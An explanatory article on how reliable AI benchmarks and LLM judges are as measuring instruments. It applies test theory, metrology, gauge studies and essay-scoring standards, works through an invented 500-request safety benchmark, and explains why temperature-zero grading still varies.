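# Testing whether an AI benchmark can be trusted: repeat measurements, perturbation tests and worst-case reporting

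## Measurement error and the parts of an AI benchmark that carry it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a procedure for scoring the answers, that people use to measure what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Benchmark scores increasingly influence which models companies release and customers buy, and how governments regulate them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such evaluations as "a common measurement instrument". Like other measurement instruments, benchmarks have errors. The makers of scales, medical tests and school examinations have long had methods for estimating the size of these errors. Some of those methods are now written into formal standards, and most can also be applied to benchmarks.

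In many benchmarks, a program called the automatic evaluator assigns the score. It can be a short script that compares each answer with an answer key, a set of unit tests that run the code a model has written, or an LLM judge, which is a second large language model that grades answers under a written instruction. Any of these evaluators can be wrong, and errors can also arise at every step before and after scoring.

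### Five parts, and what can vary in each

In an invented example, a company sends its chatbot 500 requests, many of them hazardous, collects one answer to each, and has an LLM judge grade every answer safe or unsafe. The company has decided in advance to release the chatbot only if at least 95% of the answers are safe. The judge grades 480 answers (96%) safe, so the chatbot appears to pass. These proportions are realistic. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 graded answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and found about 94% of them safe, with the judges' disagreements concentrated in the remaining 6%.

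The 500 requests are the benchmark's items. They are a sample from the much larger set of requests that users will type, which is the set the company cares about. Another 500 from that set would give a somewhat different percentage. Individual items can also be faulty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the term "item-specific error" for problems that come from the question itself, such as confusing phrasing.

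The prompt is all the text the tested model receives, including the item and any instructions, worked examples and formatting around it. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) ran seven small open models on eight tasks, using the original wording and many rewordings with the same meaning. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction of the difference followed no pattern across models. Messing found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The size of the wording effect on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its size on another.

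The model's answer is another source of measurement error. A language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the likeliest continuation. Its answers still vary in practice, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. One cause is the way a provider's computers batch requests. According to the guide, two providers can also serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities.

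An LLM judge is itself a language model, so it adds its own randomness and sensitivity to wording. Its verdicts depend on the model version, the instruction, the rubric (the written grading criteria), the sampling settings, the serving system and the answer parser, which is the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's text. Parsing failures can change which items the benchmark contains. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 210 short science answers, and 30 of the gradings failed to parse. All 30 came from three of the fifteen questions, and two of those questions lost all their answers.

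Last, a rule turns the verdicts into one number. The company uses a plain percentage. If it had collected five answers to each request, it could have averaged the verdicts, taken the majority, or counted a request as safe only if all five answers were safe. Suppose the chatbot answers every request safely 99% of the time, independently on each attempt. Averaging gives a score of 99%, while the all-five rule gives about 95%. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how often a single answer is safe and the second measures how often all five answers to a request are safe.

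### True score and error

UTA Pressbooks' *Measurement error and reducing measurement bias* uses a common textbook example, the bathroom scale. Someone steps on it twice and gets readings a tenth of a pound apart, perhaps because their stance changed, though their weight did not. Random error like this makes some readings too high and others too low, so the average becomes more stable as more readings are taken.

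Systematic error, or bias, pushes readings in one direction. *Accuracy (i.e., Validity)*, a training page from the US Office of Research Integrity, describes a weight-loss study whose scale added 10 pounds to every reading. Averaging a thousand readings from that scale would produce a very stable number that is 10 pounds too high. Weighing an object of known weight exposes the error, and the same page describes a researcher who puts a 25-pound weight on the scale three times before trusting it. In a benchmark, reference labels serve the same purpose as the known weight. They are verdicts that people accept as correct when checking an evaluator, either because experts gave them or because the way the items were built determines the correct verdict.

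A constant bias does less harm when measurements are compared with each other. The faulty scale still gave the right weight *loss* because the extra 10 pounds cancelled out between the first and last weighings. Similarly, a lenient judge can rank two chatbots correctly if it is equally lenient to both. It cannot be trusted with a rule like "at least 95%", because the bias does not cancel when a score is compared with a fixed threshold.

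Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century, writes all this as one equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E.

The term "true score" is misleading. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines it as the average of the scores that would come from repeating the measurement indefinitely. A person's true score on the faulty scale is therefore 10 pounds above their actual weight. T includes this bias, while E includes only the variation that averages out over repeated measurements.

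The estimate of random error depends on what counts as repeating the measurement, and Lee and Harris say no definition is right for all purposes. The company could run the judge again on the same 500 answers, collect fresh answers, reword the prompt, or write 500 new requests. The effects of whatever it varies show up as random error, which it can measure, while the effects of whatever it holds fixed are counted as part of the true score. Jo and Wilson formalize this for wording by adding a term to the equation, so that the observed score is the sum of true performance, an effect of the particular phrasing, and random error. They prove that with one fixed style of phrasing, no amount of data can separate true performance from the phrasing effect, because adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the results unchanged. They propose varying the phrasing and averaging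 the scores.

### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. To put a number on it, test theory looks at a group of test takers (here, a group of models) and asks how much of the spread in their scores comes from real differences between them. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, whose square root is the standard deviation (SD). If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up, and

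reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores.

A reliability of 1 means that all the spread is real, and a reliability of 0 means that all of it is error. From the same quantities comes the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the typical size of the error in the units of the score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability).

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The variance of the observed scores is 25, of which 22.5 reflects real differences between models and 2.5 is error. The standard error of measurement is the square root of 2.5, about 1.58 points, so a 95% interval around any one model's score extends roughly 3.2 points each way. When two models are compared, both scores contain error, so the gap between them has to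 reach about 4.4 points before it is unlikely to be due to error alone. Many neighbouring models on a leaderboard are separated by less than that.

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences, so it depends on who takes the test as well as on the instrument. A scale that errs by half a kilogram will rank adults by weight almost perfectly but newborns badly. In Zhu's experiment, on the 180 answers with usable verdicts, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the reference labels, which contained no errors because Zhu had built the answers from known parts. The coefficient therefore can't be read as a measure of the judge's accuracy. In simulations, Zhu then held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient moved from about 0.01 to 0.68.

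The SEM is less affected by this problem, and Lee and Harris describe it as relatively insensitive to the make-up of the group. It is also the more useful figure for a company with one chatbot and a fixed threshold. Lee and Harris caution, however, that error usually differs along the score scale, so an overall SEM can be wrong for scores near a threshold, which matter most to a release rule.

### Why reliability is necessary for validity and does not guarantee it

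Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A score that is mostly noise supports very little. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) restates the classical result from test theory that a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. At a reliability of 0.40, the correlation can be at most about 0.63, even if the predicted outcome is measured perfectly. The noise in the score is unrelated to the outcome, so it weakens the correlation.

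A highly reliable benchmark can still be invalid, just as a scale that always adds 10 pounds is consistent but wrong. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, a test with an internal consistency of 0.95 might be reliably measuring how much of the test each model had seen during training. Agreement between two judges doesn't establish validity either, because both may share a bias, such as a preference for whichever answer appears first.

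Zhu's judge made one-sided errors. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of the required points that were missing from an answer and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Suppose the company's judge errs in the same direction but at a higher rate: 30 of the 500 answers are unsafe, and the judge passes the same ten of them on every run. Each run gives 480 safe answers, so the test-retest agreement is perfect. But the correct count is 470, or 94%, and the chatbot should have failed.

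### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

As well as staying the same when nothing has changed, a useful score has to respond when the quantity it measures changes. Measurement scientists call this second property sensitivity. *Sensitivity of a measuring system*, an entry in the terminology of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), defines it as the change in the reading divided by the change in the quantity measured. A scale whose reading rises by half a kilogram when one kilogram is added has a sensitivity of 0.5. In a benchmark sensitivity test, which takes its name from this property, testers make the answers worse by a known amount and check that the score drops.

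Research on language models often uses the word "sensitivity" for a defect. Jo and Wilson use it to mean that a model's performance changes when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. "Dependence on wording" is a clearer term for this.

In medicine, sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test identifies. The equivalent for an evaluator is its detection rate, the share of bad answers that it flags. In its entry, IUPAC warns against confusing this diagnostic sense with the one used in measurement science. For example, a judge that flags every answer as unsafe has a detection rate of 100%, but its sensitivity in the measurement sense is zero, because it rates 0% of answers as safe however good or bad the chatbot becomes.

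For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, if the judge's error rates stay constant, sensitivity equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe answers that the judge flags. A judge that flags 70% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones has a sensitivity of 0.65, so when the real percentage of safe answers falls by 10 points, the reported percentage falls by 6.5 points.

### What 480 safe answers out of 500 can support

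Even if we assume for now that the company's judge is perfect, whether 96% satisfies the rule depends on what the rule covers. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that the agency published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider set of similar questions. If the company cares only about these 500 answers, 96% is the exact result and the chatbot passes. But the company presumably wants to know how the chatbot will treat the public, in which case the 500 requests are a sample and the 96% has sampling error.

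The standard error of an average is the standard deviation (SD) of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. If each safe answer scores 1 and each unsafe answer scores 0, the SD at 96% safe is √(0.96 × 0.04), or about 0.196. With 500 answers, the standard error is 0.196/√500, or about 0.0088, which is just under 0.9 of a percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, so it runs from roughly 94.3% to 97.7%.

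The 95% threshold lies inside that interval, so the chatbot may comfortably satisfy the rule or may break it. At the same observed rate, the company would need nearly 1,500 requests, about three times as many, to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%. With 500 requests, it would need 483 safe verdicts instead of 480, a difference small enough that errors by the LLM judge could account for it.

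The interval covers only the error from sampling requests. It leaves out the error from the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt, which a fuller analysis would count as separate sources of error, or variance components. In Messing's two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that counted such sources. If the company's standard error were too small by the same proportion, the real one would be between about 1.9 and 2.9 points. Sending more requests would not fix this. In Messing's simulations, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the sampling error shrank while the error from judge and wording stayed the same size.

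## What testing, engineering and medicine require of a scoring instrument

The company can calculate its sampling error with a formula, but it needs experiments to measure the error that the judge and the prompt add. People who make examinations, factory gauges, health questionnaires and chemical tests routinely run such experiments. Their professional bodies have set out the evidence they expect before anyone relies on a reading.

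### Educational testing: evidence for each use of a score

The main professional rules for tests in the United States are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly since 1966 by associations of educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). The 2014 edition requires evidence of reliability for each intended use of a score. An error that is harmless in one use can be serious in another.

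For pass-or-fail decisions, test makers are expected to estimate the percentage of test takers who would get the same result on two replications of the test, and to report the standard error near the pass line. The company's release rule is pass-or-fail. A chatbot whose true rate of safe answers is exactly 95% would pass a 500-request test about half the time, even if the benchmark separated good chatbots from bad ones very reliably. For comparisons between two scores, test makers should report the error of the difference.

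The *Standards* also require test makers to say what they varied when they estimated reliability. A report that gives a reliability of .90 must explain the figure, for example as the correlation between two forms of the test that 400 pupils took on successive days, and must describe the pupils. Where scoring involves judgement, test makers have to show both that raters agree when they score the same answers and that a test taker performs consistently from one task to the next. Two judges could agree on every answer a chatbot gives even if its safety varied widely between requests.

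AERA, APA and NCME set no minimum reliability and leave the figure to professional judgement. They ask for more precision when a decision is hard to reverse and accept less when other information will corroborate the score.

### Metrology: repeatability, reproducibility, resolution and drift

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate words for several properties that benchmark reports often treat as one. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM 200, 2012) defines repeatability as the closeness of repeated readings taken over a short period with the same procedure, operator, instrument, place and conditions. Reproducibility is the closeness of readings when the place, operator and instrument differ. Intermediate precision falls between the two and applies to readings that one laboratory takes with one procedure over a longer time, during which other conditions may change.

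ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, explains how to estimate the two extremes of precision, repeatability and reproducibility. Several laboratories measure the same material several times each. The variance within laboratories is the repeatability variance, and adding the variance between laboratories gives the reproducibility variance. The square roots of these variances are the standard deviations. Multiplying each standard deviation by 2.8 gives a limit that the difference between two single results should exceed only about 5% of the time.

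Suppose that repeat runs of a benchmark on one model have a standard deviation of 0.6 points within a laboratory, and differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.8²), or 1.0. Two runs in the same laboratory should then agree to within 1.7 points, and two runs in different laboratories to within 2.8. A developer who reports the 1.7-point figure gives outsiders little idea of what they will get when they run the benchmark themselves.

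Resolution is the smallest change in the measured quantity that produces a perceptible change in the reading. A percentage based on 500 safe-or-unsafe verdicts moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points. An LLM judge that gives nearly every answer a 7 or an 8 may have a much coarser resolution than a ten-point scale allows.

Drift is a gradual or stepwise change in readings over time that comes from the instrument itself, not from the thing measured or from known outside influences such as temperature. Laboratories detect it by measuring a stable reference object at intervals.

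### Manufacturing: the gauge study

Factories use gauges to decide which parts to accept, so they need to know how much of the variation in their readings comes from the gauge and the people using it. The standard experiment is the gauge repeatability-and-reproducibility study. *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010), a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade association of carmakers and their suppliers, describes the usual design. Three operators each measure the same ten or so parts two or three times, without seeing the earlier readings.

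In an invented example, the parts are metal pins. When one operator measures the same pin repeatedly, the readings have a standard deviation of 3 micrometres. Differences between operators have a standard deviation of 4, and real differences between pins have a standard deviation of 12. Variances add, so:

- measurement error = √(3² + 4²) = 5 micrometres
- total variation = √(5² + 12²) = 13 micrometres
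- gauge percentage = 5 ÷ 13 = 38%

AIAG generally considers a gauge acceptable below 10% and unacceptable above 30%. Between those values, it may be good enough, depending on how important the measurement is and how much a better gauge would cost. This gauge is above 30%, so it fails. The factory can also use the study to decide what to repair. If training removed all the differences between operators, the percentage would fall to 24%, whereas halving the gauge's own error would lower it only to about 34%.

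The gauge percentage is a ratio of standard deviations, while the reliability coefficient is a ratio of variances. The failed gauge has a reliability of 1 − (5/13)², or 0.85, which would look respectable for many psychological tests. AIAG's 30% limit corresponds to a reliability of 0.91, and its 10% limit to 0.99. Anyone who borrows a threshold from another field has to check which ratio it uses.

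A factory can also compare the error with the tolerance, the range of sizes it will accept. By convention, it measures the error as six standard deviations, which here is 30 micrometres. If the tolerance is 200 micrometres wide, the error is 15% of it, which puts the gauge in the middle band. The gauge is too imprecise to track small differences between pins but may be adequate for rejecting bad ones. AIAG warns against accepting or rejecting a measurement system on these percentages alone.

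### Medicine and chemistry: the smallest change that counts

A doctor who gives a patient the same questionnaire before and after treatment wants to know whether the patient has changed. COSMIN, an international group of researchers that sets standards for health measurement, therefore asks for several kinds of evidence. One is a test-retest study, in which stable patients answer the questionnaire twice, with enough time in between to forget their first answers but not enough for their health to change. COSMIN usually requires a reliability coefficient of at least 0.70.

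It also asks for the measurement error, which researchers often express as the smallest detectable change, the difference between two of a person's scores that random error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM.

The 4.4-point gap between models in the Stanford AIMS Lab example comes from this formula. COSMIN then compares the result with the smallest change that patients consider important. If patients care about a change of 3 points and the questionnaire can detect only changes of 5 or more, it isn't precise enough to follow an individual patient.

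Responsiveness is an instrument's ability to detect a change in health when one has occurred. It is the medical counterpart of sensitivity in the measurement sense. Researchers test it by predicting how scores should change in patients who have improved or got worse by some other measure, then checking the predictions.

Chemists face a related problem when they look for traces of a substance. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (Currie, 1968) distinguishes the reading that justifies reporting a substance from the amount that a test can reliably find. The chemist takes repeated readings of a blank, a sample containing none of the substance. If these have a standard deviation of σ, a blank would read more than 1.645σ above its average only 5% of the time, so the chemist can use that level as the threshold for reporting a detection.

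If a sample's true amount is exactly at that threshold, the test will miss it half the time, because half its readings will fall below the threshold. For the test to detect the substance 95% of the time, the true amount has to be about 3.29σ, twice the threshold, if the spread of readings stays constant. Currie set the limit for measuring the amount well at 10σ.

The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that a company uses to catch a decline in quality. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1 point when nothing has changed, and the company knows the normal score precisely. A fall of 1.6 points would justify an alarm, but the true decline would have to be 3.3 points for the alarm to go off 95% of the time. If the company has only one earlier run to compare with, the figures rise to 2.3 and 4.7 points.

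### Automated essay scoring, the closest precedent

Researchers have worked on marking essays by computer since the 1960s, and testing companies now use such programs in important examinations. ETS, which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, described its methods in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). A program extracts features from the essay, such as grammatical errors, word choice and organization, and a statistical model combines them into a score. Developers adjust the model so that its scores come as close as possible to the marks human raters gave a sample of essays.

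An engine that predicts human marks can be tested by comparing its scores with human marks on essays it was not trained on. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) set out acceptance criteria for this comparison that testing programmes still use widely. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a review for the testing organization ACT, collected these criteria and later additions.

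The engine's scores must first reach 0.70 in agreement with a human rater, both as a correlation and on quadratic weighted kappa. This is a version of Cohen's kappa (agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance) for marks on a scale. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed ÷ average squared difference if the marks were paired at random).

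In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023), Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues explain that 0.70 was chosen because its square is 0.49, which means roughly half the variance in scores comes from the scoring model and half from error.

This requirement still allows frequent disagreement. Suppose the engine's marks and the human's have the same average and a standard deviation of one point. Random pairing would give an average squared difference of 2, so a kappa of 0.70 allows an observed average of 0.6. The engine could disagree with the human on 60% of essays and still qualify, if it was never more than one point out. McGraw-Hill Education CTB, a test publisher whose 2014 report Wood and colleagues quote, found engines with a high weighted kappa but comparatively low exact agreement, so it also checked whether exact agreement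 fell more than 5 percentage points below the human level.

The next criterion is that an engine's agreement with a human rater may be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two human raters. If two raters agree at 0.85, an engine that agrees with them at 0.72 passes the 0.70 test but fails this one. An engine is at a disadvantage when the human raters agree at less than 0.70, because it has to learn from inconsistent marks.

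Neither rule reliably catches an engine that marks everyone slightly too high. To detect this, Williamson and colleagues use the standardized mean difference, which is the engine's average mark minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. It must stay within ±0.15 overall. The limit for any subgroup of test takers is ±0.10, because an engine can be fair on average while marking one group too high and another too low. CTB tightened the overall limit to ±0.12, reasoning that a large overall difference makes subgroup failures more likely.

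All these criteria treat human marks as the reference, but human marks also contain errors. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* points out that agreement statistics cannot show how much raters err, or in what way. In a 2002 review that Wood and colleagues quote, Yang and colleagues noted that an engine that agrees completely with a human may have copied that person's biases as well as their sound judgements.

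Casabianca and colleagues examine a statistic that compares an essay-scoring engine's marks with the average mark each essay would get from infinitely many raters. It measures the proportion by which the engine reduces the squared error in predicting that average, compared with giving every essay the same mean mark. On one item, the engine had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01, both well inside the usual limits, but it reduced the error by only 25%. The statistic has practical drawbacks because it requires at least two people to mark some of the essays, and the field has no accepted minimum value for it.

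Other critics objected to what the engines measured. *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024) examined a widely publicized 2012 study that found engines as accurate as human readers. The study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, and half its samples were one-paragraph responses instead of essays. Critics also submitted computer-generated nonsense to a public practice version of e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring engine, and received high marks. Agreement between engine and human scores on ordinary essays had not revealed this weakness, because ordinary test takers don't submit fluent nonsense.

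ETS therefore requires checks beyond agreement. Developers submit the same response repeatedly to confirm that the engine rates it the same each time, and ETS treats any difference as a fault to fix before use. Developers also test the engine separately on unusual input, such as blank, off-topic or memorized responses. Human raters at ETS take a qualifying test before they score. During scoring, supervisors check raters' accuracy by planting responses with agreed marks among the live ones, a method that would work equally well for a program.

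Testing companies also limit how they use an engine's score. In the most cautious arrangement, they use it only to check a human mark, and send the essay to a second person if the two differ widely. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes such a check score. Less cautious programmes average the two marks, and Wood and colleagues suggest that engines may score alone when little depends on the result. AI developers often rely on an LLM judge alone, even when its scores help them decide whether to release a model.

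### The requirements applied to an AI evaluator

Most of these requirements have a direct counterpart in benchmarking, and a tester can apply many of them to saved answers without rerunning the tested model.

| Requirement | Field | Counterpart for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each use | Educational testing | Separate error estimates for ranking models, comparing two models and applying a release threshold |
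| Repeatability | Metrology | Grade the same saved answers again with the same configuration |
| Reproducibility | Metrology | Have another team grade the same answers on its own system |
| Resolution | Metrology | Find the smallest difference in quality that changes the score |
| Drift | Metrology | Regrade a fixed set of answers at intervals |
| Gauge study | Manufacturing | Have several judges or instructions grade the same answers several times, and compare their spread with real differences in quality |
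| Smallest detectable change | Health measurement | State how far apart two scores must be before the gap exceeds random error |
| Responsiveness | Health measurement | Check that the score moves when the answers get better or worse |
| Detection limit | Chemistry | Grade answers known to be good, then find how many bad ones must be added before the score reliably shows it |
| Agreement, permitted loss and mean difference | Essay scoring | Compare the evaluator with two independent experts, overall and by subgroup |
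| Planted responses and unusual input | Essay scoring | Mix answers that have reference labels into each scoring run, and test blank, off-topic and manipulative answers |

Some of the older methods address problems that people evaluating AI don't have. Patients and pupils remember a test, so researchers must leave time between sessions and accept that something may change in the meantime. An LLM judge normally keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a tester can have it grade the same answer a hundred times in an hour without one grading influencing another. The tested model also keeps nothing between requests, but its developer may have trained it on the benchmark's questions, and waiting between tests won't remove the effect of that training.

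Drift is harder to control in an LLM judge than in a gauge. A factory owns its gauge, which mostly wears slowly, so a yearly calibration may be enough. ETS decides when to upgrade its engine, so it can schedule a test for each upgrade. But many LLM judges run on a provider's computers, and the provider can alter the model or the software around it without announcing the change. Stanford AIMS Lab lists such version drift among the causes of inconsistent evaluations. The change can also be sudden, so a judge that passed its checks last month may score differently today. Planting labelled answers in every run is therefore a better safeguard than checking the judge on a fixed date.

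The greatest statistical difference is the number of test takers. Casabianca and colleagues had data on 11,532 people, 568 of whom had marks from two human raters. A benchmark may have results for 20 models. With 568 independent test takers, an observed test-retest correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.88 to 0.91. With 20, the interval is about 0.76 to 0.96, which includes values that some fields would reject and others would consider excellent.

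Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes the 20 models are independent. Many models share training data or descend from the same earlier model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Twenty such models may provide no more information than a few unrelated ones. A tester can partly avoid this problem by studying how the judge grades individual answers, which are plentiful, instead of how the benchmark ranks models. But if all the answers come from a few related models, the judge's error rates may still differ on the next model, which is usually the one the company wants to test.

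The numerical limits for essay scoring may not transfer either. The judge in the company's example is well within them, with a kappa of 0.79 and a standardized mean difference of 0.08. Yet it passed ten of the 30 unsafe answers, and a chatbot that should have failed met the release rule.

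## Repeating the same measurement

A tester can check an evaluator's repeatability without experts or reference labels by giving it the same answers again and comparing the verdicts. A script that matches answers against a key will nearly always give the same verdicts, but LLM judges often don't. Published estimates of their consistency differ widely, partly because researchers gave the judges different tasks and asked for verdicts in different forms.

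### Running a test-retest study

The tester first saves the answers from the company's chatbot and reuses them in every run. If the answers were new each time, the tester couldn't tell whether a changed verdict came from the chatbot or the judge. The tester then keeps the judge's whole configuration fixed, from the model version to the answer parser, and records the settings the software actually sends.

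Two kinds of caching can affect the result. A response cache stores the judge's reply and returns it whenever the same request arrives, so repeated runs agree perfectly without the judge grading again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes therefore disabled response caching in their test of 16 judges (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026). A prefix cache stores only the calculations for the opening part of a prompt, and it can cause verdicts to change. If the provider normally uses a prefix cache, the test should include it.

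Runs a few minutes apart measure the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Runs on different days can also detect changes in the provider's system, but only if the tester makes several runs each day. With one run on Monday and one on Tuesday, any difference between them might equally have appeared between two runs on Monday. When the judge's version changes, the tester grades the same saved answers with both versions.

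The tester keeps every reply, including those the parser cannot read. Resending a request until it produces a readable verdict, or one that matches the first run, removes the failures the study is supposed to count.

The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of items, not the number of calls. Grading one answer in a 500-item benchmark ten times shows how stable that verdict is, but not how stable the other 499 are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. For GPT-4o-mini, an average of 13.3% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 7.7% to 19.4%, because verdicts changed far more often on some questions than on others. Treating all 1,450 comparisons as independent would narrow the interval to roughly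 11.6% to 15.0%, less than a third of its actual width.

Extra runs help identify unstable items but do little for the overall estimate. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried up to ten runs per judge in *Rating Roulette* and found about the same agreement as with three.

### Cohen's kappa and the rare verdict

Suppose the company tries a different judge on its 500 saved answers and runs it twice, with these results:

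| | Second run: safe | Second run: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: safe | 470 | 10 | 480 |
| First run: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The runs agree on 480 of the 500 answers, or 96%. But most answers are safe, so two judges who handed out verdicts at random in the same proportions would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

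Each run labels 96% of the answers safe and 4% unsafe. By chance, both runs would label 0.96 × 0.96 of the answers safe and 0.04 × 0.04 unsafe, so they would agree on 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If the answers had been half safe and half unsafe, and the runs had still disagreed on 20 of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.92. When one verdict is rare, chance agreement is close to 100%, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. In an example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, one label makes up 95% of verdicts. Two raters would then agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

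Some researchers avoid this effect by using Gwet's AC1, which assumes that raters agree by luck only on items where they are guessing, and that they seldom guess when a large majority of verdicts are the same. For two verdicts, its estimate of chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of safe verdicts. Here that estimate is 0.077, and AC1 is (0.960 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077), or about 0.96. In the half-and-half case, AC1 and kappa are both 0.92.

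*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports AC1 instead of kappa for this reason. Two people checked 200 pairs of answers for equivalence. They agreed on 92% of the pairs, and nearly all of those agreements were that the answers were equivalent. AC1 was 0.918. Kappa would have been about 0.1 at most on the same counts, making their judgments look almost random even though they rarely disagreed.

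However, AC1 does not show the result that matters most to the company, which is that only ten of the 20 answers the judge called unsafe in the first run were called unsafe again in the second. Kappa is close to this proportion of one half, as it generally is when a verdict is rare and the two runs use it equally often. But kappa then depends on a handful of items. If six of the 20 disagreements had been agreements, three on each verdict, kappa would have risen from 0.48 to 0.64, while raw agreement would have risen only from 96% to 97.2%. It is safest to publish all four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

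The overall score was 96% in both runs because the changes happened to cancel out, which they won't always do. If each of the 20 disagreements is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 answers. That is larger than the three extra safe verdicts the company needed to raise the bottom of its confidence interval to 95%.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

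Many evaluators set the judge's temperature to zero and assume that its verdicts will repeat. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this assumption on aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement reached about 50% on some answers near the pass/fail boundary.

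Setting the temperature to zero helped but did not eliminate differences between repeated verdicts. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even with a setting that restricted the model to its most likely continuation. Seven items chosen from near the boundary cannot show how often verdicts change across a whole benchmark, but they do show that a temperature of zero does not make grading deterministic. Temperature control is also becoming less available. Anthropic has removed it from newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports that one provider rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6.

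This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

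A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each piece of text. Providers process requests from many users together, in batches, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware divides up the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the basic routines usually give the same result for the same batch shape. But the batch varies with who else is using the service, and most providers' software is not batch-invariant, meaning that it doesn't return the same result whatever the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this batch effect from run-to-run randomness, in which even an identical batch gives different results, and describes the operations that cause such randomness as uncommon in modern language models.

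These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which continuation is most likely. But when two continuations are almost equally likely, they can reverse the order. The model then builds on the new word, and *LLM-42* (2026) notes that a single changed token can make two long outputs look very different. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict therefore has more chances to diverge than one that replies with a single word.

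Identical requests can also produce different answers depending on whether the server has cached the opening of the prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found this effect even when each request was sent alone, so that the batch could not vary. With a cached opening, the server processes fewer tokens at once, which changes the arithmetic in much the same way as batching. The paper also cites a study in which switching only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

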